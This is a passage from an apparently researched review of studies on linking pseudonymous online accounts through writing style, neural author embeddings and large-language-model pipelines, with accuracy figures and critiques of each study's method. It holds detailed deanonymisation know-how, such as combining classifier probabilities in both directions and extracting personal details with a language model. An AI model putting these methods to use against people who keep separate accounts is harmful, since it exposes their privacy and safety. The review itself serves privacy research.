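Checking whether the best candidate is clearly closer than the second best can reduce false matches. If the two are almost equally close, the similarity probably reflects something many people share. Goga and colleagues tested this on Twitter and Facebook profiles. At 95% precision, recall was 19% when they judged every pair separately, 26% when they considered only the best candidate, and 29% when they also compared it with the second best.

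They then removed every true match from the pool and ran the searches again. The method returned a profile for only 1% of the Twitter users, and about half of those profiles were duplicates or impersonations of the right person. This is a rate per search, so it is a far stricter result than a 1% rate per pair.

However, the check assumes that each person has at most one other account. That is reasonable for Facebook, which allows only one account per person, but less so for forums. One Hacker News user found their three other accounts at the top of the results, and a rule that rejects a match when the runner-up is close might have discarded all three.

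Another approach adds a verification step. *Breaking the Closed-World Assumption in Stylometric Authorship Attribution* reports that ordinary classifiers are ineffective when the author may not be among the suspects. Its method picks the most likely author, then tests whether that person wrote the text, and rejects the match if the test fails. This method had an F1 score of 0.87 in open-set tests.

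### How exposed is one account?

Average error rates are little help to someone who wants to know whether their own accounts are at risk. In 2015, Backes and colleagues approached that question by examining how well an account blends in with others in its community. In 2016, Backes and colleagues tested whether blending in makes an account harder to link.

Both studies used comments collected from Reddit in September 2014 and treated each subreddit as a separate site, so a user had a separate profile, or identity, in each one. Reddit users keep the same name in every subreddit, so the researchers knew which identities belonged together and could hide this from a simulated attacker. After filtering, 58,091 identities remained, with 15 million comments in 1,930 subreddits. They belonged to 37,935 users, so at least 46% of the users had only one identity left and therefore no match to find.

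The 2016 study measures risk by the matching set, which contains every candidate close enough to an account for the attacker to consider a possible match. To find this set, the attacker compares the account with everyone in the other subreddit, ranks them by distance and applies a threshold. A larger set makes the right candidate harder to single out. For accounts in the subreddit "news" and candidates in "worldnews", the median matching set at a distance threshold of 0.8 had 37 members.

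That gives some protection against an automated search that uses only word frequencies, but probably little against a determined stalker, who could read the posts of all 37 accounts. A large set may also not contain the right account if the owner writes very differently in the two subreddits.

Calculating a matching set requires posts from both sites, whereas (*k*,*d*)-anonymity is meant for judging an account's risk from one community alone. It adapts *k*-anonymity, a standard for databases under which at least *k* people must share the same identifying details, such as age and postcode. No two people's posts are identical, so Backes and colleagues require similarity instead. An account is (*k*,*d*)-anonymous if it belongs to a group of at least *k* accounts that resemble each other to within a limit *d*.

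In the 2015 study, *d* is the minimum similarity, but in the 2016 study it is the maximum distance, so a higher *d* means a closer group in the first and a looser one in the second. The distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and similarity is 1 minus that distance. In the four-word example, A and B have a distance of about 0.10 and a similarity of 0.90, while A and C have a distance of 0.65 and a similarity of 0.35. The 2015 study also requires all members of a group to be similar to each other, while the 2016 study only requires them to be close to the account in question.

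### A limit on the attacker's confidence

The 2015 study uses (*k*,*d*)-anonymity to calculate a limit on how confident an attacker can be. Suppose the attacker's profile of the target has a similarity of *c* to the target's real account, which belongs to a group of *k* accounts whose similarity to it is at least *d*. Distance is 1 minus similarity, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The distance from the attacker's profile to any other account in the group is therefore at most (1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*), and the similarity is at least *c* + *d* − 1.

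The study then assumes that the attacker's confidence in each candidate is proportional to its similarity. The right account stands out most when the other *k* − 1 members are as dissimilar as the triangle inequality allows. This gives an upper limit on the attacker's confidence in the right account:

*c* / (*c* + (*k* − 1)(*c* + *d* − 1))

For *c* = 0.5, *d* = 0.7 and *k* = 5, the other four accounts have similarities of at least 0.2, so the limit is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.2), or about 0.38. With a group of 50, the limit falls to about 0.05.

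The formula works only if *c* + *d* is greater than 1. In the Reddit data, average similarity was about 0.4, both within and between subreddits. Using 0.4 for both *c* and *d* gives a total of 0.8, and for *k* = 5 the formula returns −1, which is not a valid probability. Some accounts may meet the condition, because an account's closest neighbours are more similar to it than average. But a total just above 1 gives little protection. If *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.51, the limit for a group of five is 93%.

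A more serious problem is that the limit applies only to an attacker who spreads their confidence across candidates in proportion to similarity, and most linking methods don't work that way. In the worked example, the right account may have a similarity of 0.5 while the other four have 0.2. An attacker who picks the closest account will then be right every time, not 38% of the time.

A later version of the 2015 paper restates the model using distances, but it has a different problem, in that a larger group appears to give less protection. Its limit is 1 − *c* / (*c* + (*k* − 1)(*c* + *d*)), where *c* and *d* are now distances. For *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.3, this is 86% for a group of five and 99% for a group of fifty. The cause seems to be the formula for the attacker's choice, which subtracts each candidate's share of the total distance from 1. With *n* candidates, the resulting "probabilities"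 add up to *n* − 1 instead of 1.

### What the 2015 study found on Reddit

Backes and colleagues first checked whether a user's identities in two subreddits resembled each other. They usually did, and the first identity was usually closer to the second than to the average member of the group around the second. This confirms that single-word profiles capture something about a person. It doesn't show that the right account would rank first, because an account can be closer than the average member of a group without being closer than every member.

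They then tested three expectations using groups of five accounts. Finding the closest possible group is too slow for large subreddits, so they chose each group from the 25 accounts most similar to the one they were studying.

The first was that people who commented more would be easier to tell apart from their peers. They were harder to tell apart, probably because longer histories have flatter profiles. Backes and colleagues also considered whether frequent commenters write more about the subreddit's main topic, but the subreddit's twenty most common words made up only a slightly larger share of their text. Two other measurements fit the explanation based on length. The average probability of a word fell as the number of comments rose, and the closest neighbours of frequent commenters were often frequent commenters too.

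The effect seems to come largely from the length of the profiles. It is not a reason to post more, because a longer profile also gives an attacker a more accurate picture of its owner's habits. Recall rose in Rao and Rohatgi's newsgroup test when they required more text.

The attacker's calculated confidence in matching an account with the same user's account in another subreddit stayed about the same for accounts in closer groups, although the second expectation was that they would be harder to match. Accounts in close groups had more plausible rivals, but they also resembled their owners' other accounts more, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A different test in the later version of the paper showed a clearer benefit. The right account was less often among the attacker's top 1, 5, 10 or 20 candidates for accounts in larger groups.

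The third expectation held: accounts whose text contained more of the subreddit's twenty most common words blended in better.

### Why blending in is not enough

In 2016, Backes and colleagues tested whether the number of similar accounts in one community predicts the size of the matching set. When they ranked accounts by how well they blended in, the ranking was only weakly related to the size of their matching sets. The median account in "worldnews" had 37 neighbours within a distance of 0.8, the same as the median size of the matching set for accounts from "news", but these medians hide large differences between individual accounts.

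For a fairer comparison, they used the distance between a user's two accounts as the limit for both counts. The anonymity set contains the accounts within that distance of the second account, and the matching set contains those within that distance of the first. In at least 71% of cases, the anonymity set was within about 20% of the size of the matching set. It was too large for 41.2% of identities, which made them look safer than they were, but some of these errors must have been small because at most 29% of all cases were off by more than about 20%.

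This is because an attacker starts from the first account, not the second. Suppose a user's accounts in "news" and "worldnews" are 0.6 apart, and a stranger in "worldnews" is 0.3 from the user's account there but 0.8 from the one in "news". The stranger makes the "worldnews" account look well hidden, but an attacker searching from the "news" account will rank the user's "worldnews" account above the stranger's. If most of the neighbours are like this stranger, very few of them will rank above the user's account in the attacker's search.

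Backes and colleagues therefore count only the accounts that are close enough to both, which they call the local matching set. Its size was within 20% of the size of the full matching set in at least 74% of cases, barely better than the 71% for the anonymity set. Its errors are safer, though, because the local matching set is part of the full one and can never be larger, so an error can only make an account look more exposed than it is.

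This guarantee follows from the definition, so the experiment did not need to confirm it. The measure has limited practical value for an account's owner. To decide whether a neighbour belongs in the local set, the owner has to compare it with their first account, and that comparison already shows whether it belongs in the full matching set. Checking only the neighbours may still save work on a large site. An incomplete collection of posts is also enough for a cautious estimate, because adding accounts at a fixed threshold can only make the set larger.

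All of this assumes an attacker who uses single-word frequencies with the stop words removed. An attacker with a better method or other evidence could find the right account even in a large matching set.

The Reddit users also posted under one name everywhere, so they had no reason to avoid a favourite phrase in one subreddit or keep a subject out of another. Someone who uses two accounts to hide an illness from colleagues may write much less alike in the two places. Lermen and colleagues similarly caution that their own tests may overstate how many real accounts a method would find. They argue that the rate of false matches should still hold in practice, because strangers are no less alike in a test than in real life. If they are right, precision will be lower in practice than in the tests, because the method would find fewer true links while making just as many false ones.

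## How well linking works across different communities

Before large language models, researchers who tried to link accounts by writing style reported success rates from 0% to 100%. Much of this range comes from differences in how many candidates each test included, how much each person had written, whether both accounts were on the same site, and how the researchers knew which accounts matched.

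### Splitting accounts on one site

Some of the highest rates come from tests that split one account in two and try to match the halves, as Rao and Rohatgi did. In *Anti-Aliasing on the Web*, Novak, Raghavan and Tomkins (2004) used the message boards of Court TV, a US television channel about trials. They chose 100 people with at least 100 posts on a board about a murder case, removed signatures and quoted text, and randomly divided each person's posts into two sets of 50. A set averaged about 3,000 words, less than half of what Rao and Rohatgi needed. For each set, they ranked the other 199 by the KL divergence between word profiles, and the same person's other set came first 88% of the time.

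They then repeatedly joined the two sets that ranked highest as matches for each other. After 100 joins, 91 of the pairs were correct, compared with 66 when they used only misspelled words and 12 when they used only punctuation.

KL divergence beat cosine similarity in this test, although it had done poorly when Vosoughi and colleagues matched Twitter accounts to Facebook accounts. Smoothing is probably part of the reason, because heavy smoothing stops a few rare words from deciding the result. Novak and colleagues got their best results when each profile was 2% the account's own word frequencies and 98% the average for everyone. Suppose a word makes up 0.001% of everyone's text and appears once in 3,000 words in one set but never in the other. If the profiles keep 90% of their own frequencies, the word's probability is about 300 times as high in the first profile as in the second. If they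 keep 2%, it is about 1.7 times as high.

Dividing the posts at random made the task easier, because parts of the same argument could end up in both sets. When Novak and colleagues searched for real second accounts, their method grouped a moderator with another user who also answered questions about the forum software. A shared side topic like this will also make two halves of one account look more alike. When they added posts from a board about the Iraq war, one person's posts on the two subjects tended not to group together, so they removed or down-weighted words that were much more common on one board.

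*Are 140 Characters Enough?* (Almishari, Kaafar and colleagues, 2014) reports similar results from much larger pools. The method counted only pairs of letters, of which there are 676, and chose the account whose profile made the unknown tweets most probable. One pool contained 8,262 people who had each posted at least 2,000 tweets in about six months, and the other contained 10,000 people with 300 to 400 tweets each. Given 100 random tweets from one person, the method picked the right account 95% of the time in the first pool and 87% in the second. Given only 20 tweets, it ranked the right account in the top ten for about 95% of people in the first pool and about 80% in the second.

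These users were unusually active. Only 1.4% of the 15.9 million people in the original data had posted 300 tweets or more, and 73% had posted ten or fewer. Almishari and colleagues also kept all of each person's tweets, so the letter counts may partly reflect the friends a person often mentioned or the sites they linked to.

### Searching 100,000 accounts

The 2012 study by Narayanan and colleagues included an easy test and a harder one. In the easy test, they removed a few posts, typically three, from a blog and searched 100,000 blogs for the one they came from. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* reports that the right blog came first in 20% of searches and was in the top 20 in 35%. Blogs in the data had about 20 posts on average. For those with 40 to 50, accuracy rose to between 30% and 35%.

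The harder test used about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both in a Google profile. Each trial removed one blog of a pair and searched the other 99,999 for its partner. The partner ranked first about 12% of the time. When the method answered only at fairly high confidence, more than half of its answers were right, but it found only about 6% of the partners.

An accuracy of 12% is impressive when a random guess has a one in 100,000 chance of being right. But it is lower than the 20% reached with only three posts, even though the method now had a whole blog. The change of setting must have lowered accuracy by more than the extra text raised it. Narayanan and colleagues had restricted their roughly 1,200 features to style, such as function words, capital letters and sentence structure, so a change of subject alone should have had a limited effect. A person may also write more formally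 or more emotionally in one blog than in the other.

Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik (2016), in *Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study*, got better results on a pool of the same size. They reused the Yelp, Flickr and Twitter accounts that Goga and colleagues had matched by email address. Their first method compared accounts on one or a few kinds of feature, such as words or three-letter sequences, but adding more kinds at once made the results worse. Their second method used 12 kinds of feature one at a time, in random order. It ranked all the candidates by one kind, discarded the less similar half, then repeated this with the next kind on the candidates that remained.

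The table shows how often the right account came first. The first column of results is for the simple method, and the others are for repeated halving.

| Search | Simple method, 1,000 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr to Twitter | 67% | 94% | 86% | 54% |
| Yelp to Twitter | 59% | 88% | 77% | 18% |
| Flickr to Yelp | 13% | 86% | 63% | not tested |
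| Twitter to Yelp | 11% | 63% | 45% | not tested |
| Yelp to Flickr | 5% | 66% | 29% | not tested |
| Twitter to Flickr | 11% | 54% | 38% | not tested |

The researchers left four-letter sequences out of the test with the largest pool, 100,000 candidates, because the computer ran short of memory. With the same sequences left out, accuracy with 10,000 candidates was 80% for Flickr to Twitter and 68% for Yelp to Twitter, so the tenfold increase in pool size lowered accuracy by 26 and 50 percentage points, respectively.

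Finding a Yelp reviewer's Twitter account was easier than finding a Twitter user's Yelp account, although both searches involved the same 153 people. Almishari and colleagues had expected the opposite, because reviews have no length limit. They suggest that Twitter profiles are more revealing because people tweet about anything, while Yelp reviews are mostly about restaurants and other businesses. Apps that post the same photograph to both Flickr and Twitter may partly explain the good results from Flickr to Twitter, if they also copy the caption.

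The accounts held more text than the stated minimum of 1,000 words suggests. An earlier version of the paper, released under evidently invented names (Tweeter, Yelper and Flickerer, 2015), reports that removing posts in other languages and accounts with little text reduced the matched pairs from 1,889 to 153 for Yelp and Twitter and from 13,629 to 299 for Flickr and Twitter. The remaining Yelp users averaged 122 reviews of 139 words, or about 17,000 words each.

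In a pool of 70,000, Almishari and colleagues found 60% of true matches from Flickr to Twitter and 36% from Yelp to Twitter. They compare these results with the 13% and 9% that Goga and colleagues found from language alone. They call their false positive rates negligible, but those rates are per pair of accounts. Every search returned an account, so 40% of the Flickr searches named the wrong person. Some of the improvement must also come from dropping the short accounts.

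### What changes when people change sites

To isolate the effect of changing sites, Overdorf and Greenstadt's *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* (2016) tested how well the same people could be identified from their writing within one kind of site and across two. They found about 200 people who had written at least 10,000 words both on a WordPress blog and on Twitter, and about 100 who had written that much on both Reddit and Twitter. They removed links and hashtags and cut the text into 500-word pieces. For each test, they trained a classifier on half of each person's text from one site, using about 20,000 features that included letter sequences, word sequences, punctuation and misspellings. The classifier then estimated the probability that each candidate had written an unknown piece. They used at most 50 candidates per test because larger tests took too long to run.

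The classifier was right 83.5% of the time when the known and unknown writing came from the same kind of site, and 34.3% of the time when they came from different kinds.

People's writing differed greatly between sites. The average distance between a person's blog features and tweet features was about 2,700, compared with about 720 between two halves of their blog and 670 between two halves of their tweets. Tweets written on a phone and on a desktop computer differed much less, and accuracy fell much less.

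Keeping only the features that change least between sites made the results worse. In a test that used blogs to identify who wrote tweets, accuracy fell from 37.6% with all the features to 31.2% with the 1,000 most stable ones. The features that best distinguished the writers were also among those that changed most. Using only function words did not help either. In one test, letter sequences alone did slightly better than the full set, at 41% against 35%.

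Overdorf and Greenstadt had more success with three changes to how the classifier was trained and used.

The first was mixed training, which adds tweets by people who are not candidates to the training data. Suppose only one of the candidate bloggers writes "u" for "you". A classifier trained only on blogs will treat "u" as strong evidence for that blogger, so it will attribute many strangers' tweets to the same person. Training on the added tweets makes it give "u" less weight and rely more on habits that distinguish people on both sites. This works even if the unknown account has only 500 words, because the extra tweets come from other people.

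If the unknown account is longer, the classifier can score each 500-word piece separately and average the probabilities. Unlike a simple vote, averaging takes account of confidence. For example, if three pieces give candidate A probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, and candidate B 0.50, 0.50 and 0.05, B wins the vote two to one, but A has the higher average probability, 0.60 to 0.35.

The last change requires enough text in both accounts, perhaps 4,500 words, to train a classifier on each. One classifier trains on the blogs and classifies the tweets, and the other does the reverse. Multiplying their probabilities favours pairs that match in both directions. The two classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so combining them was considerably more accurate than using either alone.

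Overdorf and Greenstadt summarise the improvement as "up to 70%". They also say that the three changes together gave better results than the basic method gets within one site. That would normally mean more than 70%, so the 70% figure may leave out the case where both accounts are long.

### Real second accounts

In *Doppelgänger Finder* (2014), Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had already multiplied the probabilities from both directions. They developed this approach because earlier methods for finding duplicate accounts had been tested on authors whose writing had been split artificially. They found that those methods were less accurate on accounts that people had actually kept separately.

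Afroz and colleagues used 200 blogs by 100 people, taken from the Google-profile data that Narayanan and colleagues had used. They removed blogs with several authors, checked the remaining pairs by hand, and kept half the blogs for the final test. Two older methods that compared accounts by distance did much worse than the new method, and one did about as well as guessing. Afroz and colleagues did not try to find better features for the older methods, which may explain part of the gap.

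To compare accounts A and B, the method trains a classifier on every account except A and then uses it to estimate who wrote A's posts. The classifier has to divide its probability among the other accounts, and B should get a large share if the same person owns both A and B. The method repeats this with B left out and multiplies the two probabilities. If B gets a probability of 0.3 for A's posts and A gets 0.2 for B's posts, the score is 0.06. On the 100 test blogs, a threshold of 0.004 gave a recall of 88% and a precision of 95%.

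They also tested it on leaked data from two German-language forums where people traded stolen credit cards. Accounts on the two forums counted as a match if they had the same email address. The 179 accounts with more than 4,500 words each included 28 matching pairs and 123 accounts with no match. The method found 23 of the pairs and made four false links, for a recall of 82% and a precision of 85%.

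One of these forums banned people for having more than one account, so its members had a reason to hide theirs. Afroz and colleagues compared 221 members (24,310 possible pairs) and read the messages of the 21 pairs with the highest scores. They judged that ten pairs were the same person and three more probably were, all with different usernames. The usual proof was a shared instant-messaging number, but the classifier also counted sequences of digits, so the shared number might itself have raised the score. The comparison also used private messages, which an ordinary visitor could not read. In a separate attribution test on this forum, precision was 83% for private messages and 60% for public posts, though the public test had more candidates.

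Other tests on real second accounts have been small. Almishari and colleagues searched the web for people who had publicly said they tweeted from more than one account, and found 14. Most had a general personal account and another for a subject such as work or politics. Given 50 tweets from one account, the letter-pair method ranked the person's other account first in all 14 cases, even among about 10,000 strangers. With so few people, the method's true success rate could be lower, since a method that works 81% of the time would still get all 14 right about once in twenty attempts. The strangers' tweets were also from 2009, while the 14 people's tweets were collected later, so changes in how people used Twitter may have made the right account easier to pick out.

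Overdorf and Greenstadt tested their methods on three people who had written in a different persona and later admitted it. Each search had ten candidates, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

| Hidden account | Basic method | Averaging | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satirical blog in the voice of a chief executive | 70% | 100% | 87% |
| Parody account on Twitter | 3% | 0% | 22% |
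| Twitter account under a novelist's pen name | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The novelist's account had 30,000 words and the known blog 171,000, so a shortage of text cannot explain that failure. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that adopting a persona can sometimes defeat methods that work well on people who are not hiding.

Novak and colleagues also searched for real duplicates among 400 accounts on the murder-case board. Their program found 58 groups of two or more accounts. Some were obvious from the usernames, so they checked 12 that weren't and judged nine correct and two wrong, with one unclear. They based these decisions partly on habits such as leaving out apostrophes, which the program could also detect, so the researchers and the program might both have mistaken two people with the same habits for one.

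More recently, Kaufman (2023), in *Linking Alt Accounts*, tried a similar search on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum, for people interested in effective altruism. Kaufman trained a program on half of the data and reports that it consistently linked accounts when tested on the other half. It also identified at least one undisclosed second account that Kaufman already knew about. There is no error rate to compare with the other studies, because Kaufman published neither the code nor the scores and looked at the output only enough to be fairly sure that the program worked. Still, the test shows that one person could search whole forums this way as a side project before the newest language models existed.

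### How researchers know which accounts match

Researchers can measure accuracy only if they know which accounts belong to the same person, and each way of finding this out leaves out some of the people who most want to keep their accounts separate.

Splitting accounts in two gives researchers as many pairs as they need, each known to come from one author. But the two halves come from the same site and usually involve the same subjects and acquaintances, and nobody has tried to write differently in the second half. The results therefore overstate how accurately separate accounts can be linked. Splitting at random probably exaggerates accuracy more than splitting by date, because a random split puts parts of the same conversations in both halves.

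Self-declared links, which Vosoughi and colleagues also used, give a more realistic test because they connect real accounts that may differ in subject and tone. The test is still generous, since people who advertise both accounts have no reason to disguise their writing. Errors in the labels, however, can make a method look less accurate than it is. For example, it may rightly fail to match a listed blog that has several authors. Afroz and colleagues found that many of the blog pairs in their data included group blogs.

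Email look-up can find people who have never mentioned one account on the other, but it misses anyone careful enough to use a separate address. In the two credit-card forums, 562 and 364 members had registered with well-known disposable email services, and those who used a different address on each forum could not appear among the 28 known pairs. The results therefore probably overstate how well linking works on people who are hiding, though perhaps by less than results based on self-declared links do. An address shared by a couple or a small business has the opposite effect, because it labels two people's accounts as a match.

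Shared usernames are a reliable way to check matches within one site, as in the Backes studies of Reddit. Across sites, two strangers may have chosen the same name, and a method that correctly tells them apart will be marked as missing a match. Overall, though, checking against shared usernames makes linking look more accurate than it is, because people who use the same name everywhere aren't trying to keep their accounts separate.

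Any pool may also contain true pairs that the researchers don't know about. If two of the 100 users on the murder-case board were the same person, a method that linked them would be marked wrong. Measured precision can therefore be too low, especially on forums where second accounts are common.

### Why the results differ so much

The next table compares the main tests. "Ranked first" is the share of searches in which the right account came first.

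| Study and test | Candidates | Text | How true matches were known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues, one message board | 199 | About 3,000 words per half | Random split | 88% ranked first |
| Narayanan and colleagues, posts to blog | 100,000 | Usually 3 posts, against about 20 | Random split | 20% ranked first |
| Narayanan and colleagues, blog to blog | 99,999 | A whole blog on each side | Self-declared | 12% ranked first |
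| Almishari and colleagues, tweets | 10,000 | 100 tweets, against 200 to 300 | Random split | 87% ranked first |
| Almishari and colleagues, second Twitter accounts | About 10,000 | 50 tweets, against a whole account | Self-declared | 14 of 14 ranked first |
| Afroz and colleagues, blogs | 100 | At least 4,500 words per author | Self-declared, checked by hand | 88% recall, 95% precision |
| Afroz and colleagues, two card forums | 179 | More than 4,500 words per account | Email | 82% recall, 85% precision |
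| Overdorf and Greenstadt, same kind of site | Up to 50 | 500 words, against about 5,000 | Split | 83.5% ranked first |
| Overdorf and Greenstadt, different kinds of site | Up to 50 | 500 words or more, against about 5,000 | Self-declared | 34.3% ranked first, up to 70% with adjustments |
| Almishari and colleagues, Flickr to Twitter | 100,000 | At least 1,000 words per account | Email | 54% ranked first |
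| Almishari and colleagues, Yelp to Twitter | 100,000 | At least 1,000 words per account | Email | 18% ranked first |

The table's results for 50 and 100,000 candidates are based on different amounts of text, so they don't show that the smaller group is harder to search. Overdorf and Greenstadt's 34.3%, with 50 candidates, is for a single 500-word piece. The 54% for Flickr to Twitter, with 100,000 candidates, is for whole accounts, most of them probably much longer than the minimum. Averaging over several pieces was one of the changes that raised Overdorf and Greenstadt's figure.

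Comparisons within a study are more informative because more of the conditions stay the same. With the same people and the same classifier, changing sites reduced accuracy from 83.5% to 34.3%. Making the pool ten times larger reduced it from 68% to 18% when linking from Yelp to Twitter. Changing only the method raised it from 11% to 63% when linking from Twitter to Yelp. Each of these changes can alter accuracy by a factor of two or more, so studies that differ in all three may report very different numbers without contradicting each other.

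The tests also differ in whether the method could return no match. In all the tests that report only how often the right account ranked first, every search had a right answer. In the table, only the card-forum test also ran searches for many accounts with no known match, and even there almost a third of the accounts had a known match. The method's precision would probably be much lower where matches are as rare as in the illness-forum example.

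## What neural networks and large language models add

In the methods described so far, a researcher decides what to count. A neural network can instead learn which features of a text distinguish one writer from another, given enough examples. Large language models can also match accounts by the facts people mention in their posts, and can sometimes name an author without searching. Some of the reported improvements over older methods are very large, but several studies compared against weak methods, and none of the studies below tested a current large language model against a well-tuned word-frequency profile on the same accounts.

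### Author embeddings

An author embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from a sample of someone's writing. Analysts can use embeddings, like word-frequency profiles, to measure the distance between two accounts. Each number in a profile belongs to a particular word, but the numbers in an embedding have no obvious meaning on their own. The network is trained to place samples by the same author closer together and samples by different authors further apart.

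In *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained such a network on 300 million Reddit posts by a million users. Nobody had to label the data, because the usernames already showed which posts belonged together. Training used three samples at a time: an anchor, a second sample from the same account (the positive) and a sample from another account (the negative). The error for each set of three, called the triplet loss, is:

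loss = max(0, distance(anchor, positive) − distance(anchor, negative) + margin)

The margin was 0.2. Suppose the two samples from one account are 0.5 apart and the stranger's sample is 0.6 from the anchor. The stranger's sample is only 0.1 further away, which is 0.1 short of the margin, so the loss is 0.1 and training adjusts the network slightly. If the stranger's sample were 0.7 away, the loss would be zero and the network would not change. Khan and colleagues took each account's samples from different periods so that the network could not succeed just by recognising what someone was discussing that week.

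Like n-gram methods, the network read text in short runs, each two to four word fragments long. Runs of more than five fragments made the ranking worse. The main advance was learning which combinations of fragments matter and combining evidence from up to 16 posts. In one comparison, a network that learned to combine posts placed the right account in its top four in 67% of searches, compared with 40% for one that processed each post separately and averaged the results.

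In a test on 111,396 Reddit accounts, using 16 posts from each, searches based on text alone ranked the right account in the top eight 51% of the time. Adding the hour of each post raised this to 59%, and adding the subreddit raised it to 76%. The subreddit would be much less useful for linking accounts that someone keeps for different subjects. About a third of the accounts also had earlier posts in the training data, which may have made them easier to recognise.

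LUAR, short for Learning Universal Authorship Representations, came out the same year. According to *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026), it builds its author embeddings from those of a general language model. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested LUAR on blogs, although it was trained on Reddit data. LUAR rated same-author pairs as more alike than different-author pairs 76% of the time when each sample was a single post, and 96% when each was five posts.

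LUAR doesn't transfer this well to every kind of writing. *Layered Insights* (2025) trained it on different pairs of collections of writing, then used it to search for Reddit authors. After training on Reddit and fan fiction, 56% of searches placed the right author in the top eight. When Amazon reviews replaced Reddit in the training data, only 20% did. A newer method that used every layer of the network, not only the last, raised these figures to 64% and 30%. An analyst searching an unusual forum may therefore need training data from similar forums.

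People also write differently in different places, so a single point may describe an author poorly. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) represents each author as a mixture of several styles. It tested this on 2,669 Reddit users who had each posted in at least ten subreddits. The right author was in the top eight 68% of the time when the test posts came from subreddits missing from the training data, compared with 75% when the researchers divided the posts at random.

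That drop is much smaller than the one Overdorf and Greenstadt found when people moved between blogs, Twitter and Reddit. But the newer test used only Reddit, and placing the right match in the top eight is easier than ranking it first. The training data also included each person's writing from several communities, while someone searching for the laboratory worker's other account may have posts from only one.

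### Tests against word counts on the same data

Three studies tested simple counting methods and neural networks on the same texts. The error rates in the table are measured at the threshold where a method wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often.

| Test | Counting method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: error rate for linking accounts within a subreddit | 34% | 13% |
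| Huang and colleagues: error rate for judging pairs of texts | 21% | 8% |
| Huang and colleagues: text by the same author in the top five | 20% | 26% |
| *Theory-Grounded Evaluation*: same-author blog samples rated more alike | 54% | 76% with one post, 96% with five |

The networks did better in every row, but by very different amounts. The test by Khan and colleagues compared 100 posts from a known account with just four posts from each of 5,000 others in the same subreddit. That left little text for counting, and topic words were less useful because everyone was discussing similar things. The network could also use the hour of posting, while the counting method, TF-IDF, had only the text. The network's 13% error rate still means about 660 wrong accounts in each search.

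A neural network does not help much if its training was unrelated to authorship. Khan and colleagues also tried a general sentence encoder, a network that represents the meaning of a text. Its error rate was 36%, slightly worse than that of TF-IDF. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) reports that a simple classifier using style features also beat general sentence embeddings on Reddit comments. The researchers had wanted to include LUAR but left it out because its training data seemed to overlap with their test data.

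Larger general models did better in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, although they too were not trained specifically on authorship. On English texts, the best one ranked a text by the right author in its top five 27% of the time, against 15% for TF-IDF with sequences of three to five characters. In Arabic, TF-IDF was narrowly the best of all, at 25.4% against 25.2%. This may be because the models had seen less Arabic, but the comparison wasn't designed to test that.

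Weerasinghe, Singh and Greenstadt, in *Using Authorship Verification to Mitigate Abuse in Online Communities* (2022), show how much better a well-designed counting method can be than these fairly basic ones. They measured punctuation, function words, misspellings, and sequences of characters and of grammatical labels. They then calculated the difference in every feature for each pair of accounts, and trained a classifier on pairs already known to match or not, to learn how much weight to give each difference. Many of the non-matching training pairs were by people posting in the same subreddit, so that the classifier would rely less on topic.

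With 40 Reddit comments per sample, or about 1,240 tokens, the method rated same-author pairs as more alike than different-author pairs 95% of the time. The figure was 91% between Reddit and Twitter, although the method was trained on only 680 users. Both results come from comparing pairs, and Weerasinghe and colleagues found that performance declined when true matches were extremely rare.

They also compared their method with AdHominem, a neural network, on pairs of fan-fiction stories. Their method did better with a small training set but worse with a large one. This fits the comparison by Nini and colleagues, in which LambdaG, the grammar-based counting method, did better than LUAR on most collections. Some of the advantage that people attribute to neural networks may come from learning on many known pairs, which a counting method can also do.

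### Adding the network of contacts

A person's contacts can add to the evidence from their writing. *StyleLink* (Xu and Fung, 2025) linked accounts on X, formerly Twitter, to accounts on Foursquare, where people leave tips about places. It described each account's writing with 274 features, including misspellings and abbreviations. A graph neural network, which works on connected items, then combined each account's features with those of its contacts. Another network learned from pairs of accounts known to belong to the same person how to convert an account's position among X users into a position among Foursquare users.

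The study used 70% of its 1,609 known account pairs for training. For the rest, the best version placed the right account in the top ten 57.5% of the time. Its average precision across different list lengths was 9.2% higher than that of the strongest earlier method, which used contacts but no writing features. The two methods also processed the contacts differently, so style may explain only part of the gain. Leaving out any one of the four groups of style features lowered the top-ten result by at most 1.4 percentage points.

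This approach needs many links that are already known, so it is more practical for a platform or researcher than for a stalker. It is also less likely to work on people who keep separate circles of contacts. The laboratory worker, for example, might follow colleagues from one account and nobody from the other.

### Matching accounts by what their owners disclose

Suppose the laboratory worker mentions a greyhound in the staff forum, and writes in the bipolar forum about a rescue dog that used to race. The two posts may share no distinctive words, so a word-frequency profile would not link them. A large language model can recognise that both probably describe the same kind of dog. One such detail does little to identify someone, but a dog, a home town, a profession and an allergy together may fit only one person.

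Lermen and colleagues built a system that compares accounts mainly in this way. It has four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads an account's posts and summarises details that could help to identify the owner, such as location, work, interests and opinions.
2. Search: the system converts each summary into an embedding of its meaning and finds the candidates with the most similar summaries.
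3. Reason: a language model compares the account with a shortlist of candidates and picks the most likely match.
4. Calibrate: the system estimates how reliable each match is, so that it can abstain when the evidence is weak.

Comparing 1,000 accounts with 89,000 candidates would take 89 million judgements, far too many for an expensive model. The embeddings cheaply narrow the candidates to a shortlist, and the model then reads only the closest summaries.

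The researchers ran three main tests. In the first, they tried to match 987 people's profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, to their Hacker News accounts. These people had linked to LinkedIn from Hacker News, so the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. The second test divided each person's Reddit posts between the main film subreddit and five smaller ones, and kept only their opinions of films. The third split each Reddit account's comments into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, with at least 100 comments in each.

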